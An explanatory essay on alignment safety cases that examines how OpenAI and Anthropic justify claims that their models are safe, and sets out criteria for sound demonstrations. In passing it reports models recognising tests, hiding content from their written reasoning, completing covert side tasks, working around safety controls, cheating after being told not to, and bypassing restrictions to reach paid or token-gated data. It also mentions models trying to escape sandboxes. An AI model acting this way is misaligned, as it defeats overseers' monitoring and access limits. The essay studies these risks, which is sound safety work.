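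The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend tracking whether a model recognises tests and setting thresholds at which such recognition blocks the run. They also recommend using checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training, to attack the test environment. A checkpoint is about as close to the target model as anyone could test, since it is the same model at an earlier stage, but it may lack an ability that appears later in the run.

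OpenAI also uses evidence from smaller training runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale to "establish more evidence of alignment". The company had recently seen how such evidence can fall short. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and then restored limited access.

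Perhaps for this reason, OpenAI relies little on the claim that its models are aligned. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training it depends more on monitoring and on keeping the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no live internet access. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox.

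This reduces the need for alignment evidence to transfer, but the evidence about containment can also go out of date. A sandbox that held against this year's strongest models may not hold against next year's. OpenAI can update the evidence by repeating the attack with each new model, and a successful escape is much easier to recognise than a hidden objective.

### What Anthropic relies on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In its summary, the model's *System Card* (2026) says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low, as set out in a risk report from the month before. The overall conclusion therefore carries forward an assessment that Anthropic had made mainly about other models. Anthropic bases its conclusions about what Opus 5.5 can do more directly on tests of that model, though it still often compares the results with those of an earlier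 model, Mythos 5.1.

The argument about misalignment is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely. Four claims support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
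- The training of the models in question was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The alignment assessment of those models makes it unlikely.

The first two pieces of evidence come from other models or other training, while the last two concern the models themselves. The conclusion is stronger than any one of them would justify alone, which is reasonable only if they are largely independent. The first and last may not be, because Anthropic compares its successive models using the same automated audit of behaviour. If all of the models had learned to recognise that audit, both pieces of evidence would be weaker. The conclusion matters because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the conclusion were false.

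Anthropic lists limitations that affect the use of evidence from earlier models: abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, and models might recognise tests more often, or be better at acting covertly, than it believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports some evidence on covert action. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Monitoring of internal use had found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring works.

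When a conclusion depends on an earlier assessment, mistakes in that assessment also carry over. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argued from three premises: the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, it showed no new worrying properties, and Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This changed the third premise, although Opus 5 itself had not changed.

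Outside readers have made related criticisms. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators in that assessment were largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts were too confident for the methods used, not that the model was unsafe. In *Claude Opus 5*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz thinks it reasonable to judge whether Opus 5 crosses a danger threshold by comparing it with Mythos 5. But he objects that the autonomy tests are saturated, meaning models now score too highly for the tests to tell them apart, and that Anthropic relies on impressions instead.

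### What makes a demonstration worth including

A predictor that would fail in the scheme should probably fail the test too, and saturated tests don't meet this basic requirement. The test also has to include enough harmful plans to reveal the failure. To show with 95% confidence that the predictor wrongly approves fewer than 1% of harmful plans, the company needs to test it on about 300 harmful plans of the relevant kind and find that it approves none. The original 1,000 plans may have included only a handful of these.

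The developer should also record the prediction beforehand, along with the score that would count as failure. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to set the passing score at 80% after seeing a result of 82%. Gao and colleagues followed this rule by choosing their best-of-n formula before running the longer searches. OpenAI's proposed blocking thresholds could serve the same purpose if nobody changes them during the run.

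A method that works unchanged on a more capable model is better evidence than one the developer retuned until it worked. Developers could also test their safety cases this way with little extra work. Before auditing a new model, they could use the previous model's safety case to predict the results, and afterward publish how far off the predictions were. After several generations, they would have a record of successful and failed predictions with which to judge the side-claim that successive models are alike.

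Someone should have tried hard to break the result. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the claim to have found all the important ways debate can give wrong answers needs evidence of enough attempts to find others. The attackers shouldn't all share the developer's assumptions, which is a reason to include outside people and models from other companies.

Finally, the developer should state what would make the demonstration out of date. A new release is the obvious trigger, but Buhl and colleagues note that an agent that keeps learning during deployment may become able to do harm in fewer steps. OpenAI has proposed an industry-wide trigger. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards are sufficient before building systems beyond an agreed capability level. The first threshold would focus on whether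 developers can reliably monitor a model.

The company would define these levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories would find it hard to compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at long tasks without reaching the next level. It would be safer to repeat each demonstration when the conditions it depends on change. For example, if a result holds because people can follow the plans, the developer should repeat the demonstration when people can no longer follow them.

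### The approval predictor's safety case

The table applies these criteria to the six premises of the approval-predictor scheme. The 950 correct predictions are the invented result from the original example, and the other evidence is real.

| Premise | Evidence available | Evidence missing | Event that makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test measures the subtask | 950 of 1,000 verdicts matched | A score, with a pass mark set beforehand, on about 300 plans written to win approval while doing harm | The test plans leak into training data, or the model starts to recognise the test |
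| The scheme needs the subtask, and it is enough with the other parts | An argument that rating plans before acting removes a reason to deceive the rater | A record of how often plans that informed people approved turned out badly | The company gives the system new powers, or changes how it describes plans |
| The task stays the same | Success on plans that people can understand | Verdicts reached after long study of much harder plans | The generator uses ideas that were absent from the test |
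| The ability carries over | Smooth improvement in many abilities, but weak results when small models supervised reward modelling | A frozen training method, tried on several newer models | A new base model or training method |
| The ability governs behaviour | Models usually do as people ask, but some cheat after being told not to | Trials that lower the estimate for a tempting plan and check that the system drops it | Any further training of the system that chooses |
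| The parts work together | Experiments in which optimising against a reward model eventually lowered true quality | A month-long search for plans that fool the predictor, with people checking the winners | A stronger generator, or a longer search than the one tested |

The company could start collecting much of the missing evidence today. It can write harmful plans, lower an estimate or run a long search without the target model, and a bad result from any of these would save it from building the rest of the scheme.

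The main problem is that once plans become hard enough, no panel can reach a verdict worth predicting, however long it studies them. The company could respond by restricting the system to plans that a panel can understand within, say, a week, much as Buhl and colleagues limit their agent to an offline datacentre. This would make the scheme less useful but easier to defend.

A stronger generator damages the safety case most, because it affects two premises at once, or three if the company also trains a new predictor from the same model. If the company upgraded the generator every two months but reviewed its safety case every six, it would rely on out-of-date evidence most of the time. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and a system card with each release. It has also begun to publish separate accounts of unexpected behaviour between releases. For example, *Investigating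 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Such reports could alert a developer, before the next scheduled review, that a premise has failed.

### The objection that safety cases give false assurance

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases take their name from safety-critical industries but follow too little of those industries' practice. In those industries, a safety case is a tool for finding and reducing hazards throughout a system's life. Researchers have instead presented alignment safety cases largely as justifications that a developer produces after building the system. A writer who already wants to deploy is likely to use the case to search for supporting evidence. A large diagram can then make a guess look like an engineering result,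 and readers may not notice that the rest of the argument depends on one unsupported side-claim.

The best reply is that a developer who doesn't write the argument down relies on the same guesses, but nobody else can find them. Writing it down lets others see where the guesses are, as with the blank boxes in Buhl and colleagues' sketch. Writing the sketch also gave Buhl and colleagues research ideas that became the basis of the alignment section of their institute's research agenda.

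That reply is more convincing for researchers with no product to sell than for companies with a model to release. OpenAI's guidelines address part of the objection because they call for the documentation before a training run continues, when the developer can still change the system. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case, that any one of them could veto the run, and that those responsible for the run would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. However, the reviewers it names all work for the company, and a manager whose performance review depends on a safety case has reasons to make it persuasive as well as correct.

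The reviews can reach unwelcome conclusions, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk. These two cases don't show how often reviewers accept a bad argument. A company could measure this by secretly mixing flawed safety cases with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones its reviewers reject. Some could be missing a side-claim, and others could omit a failed test.
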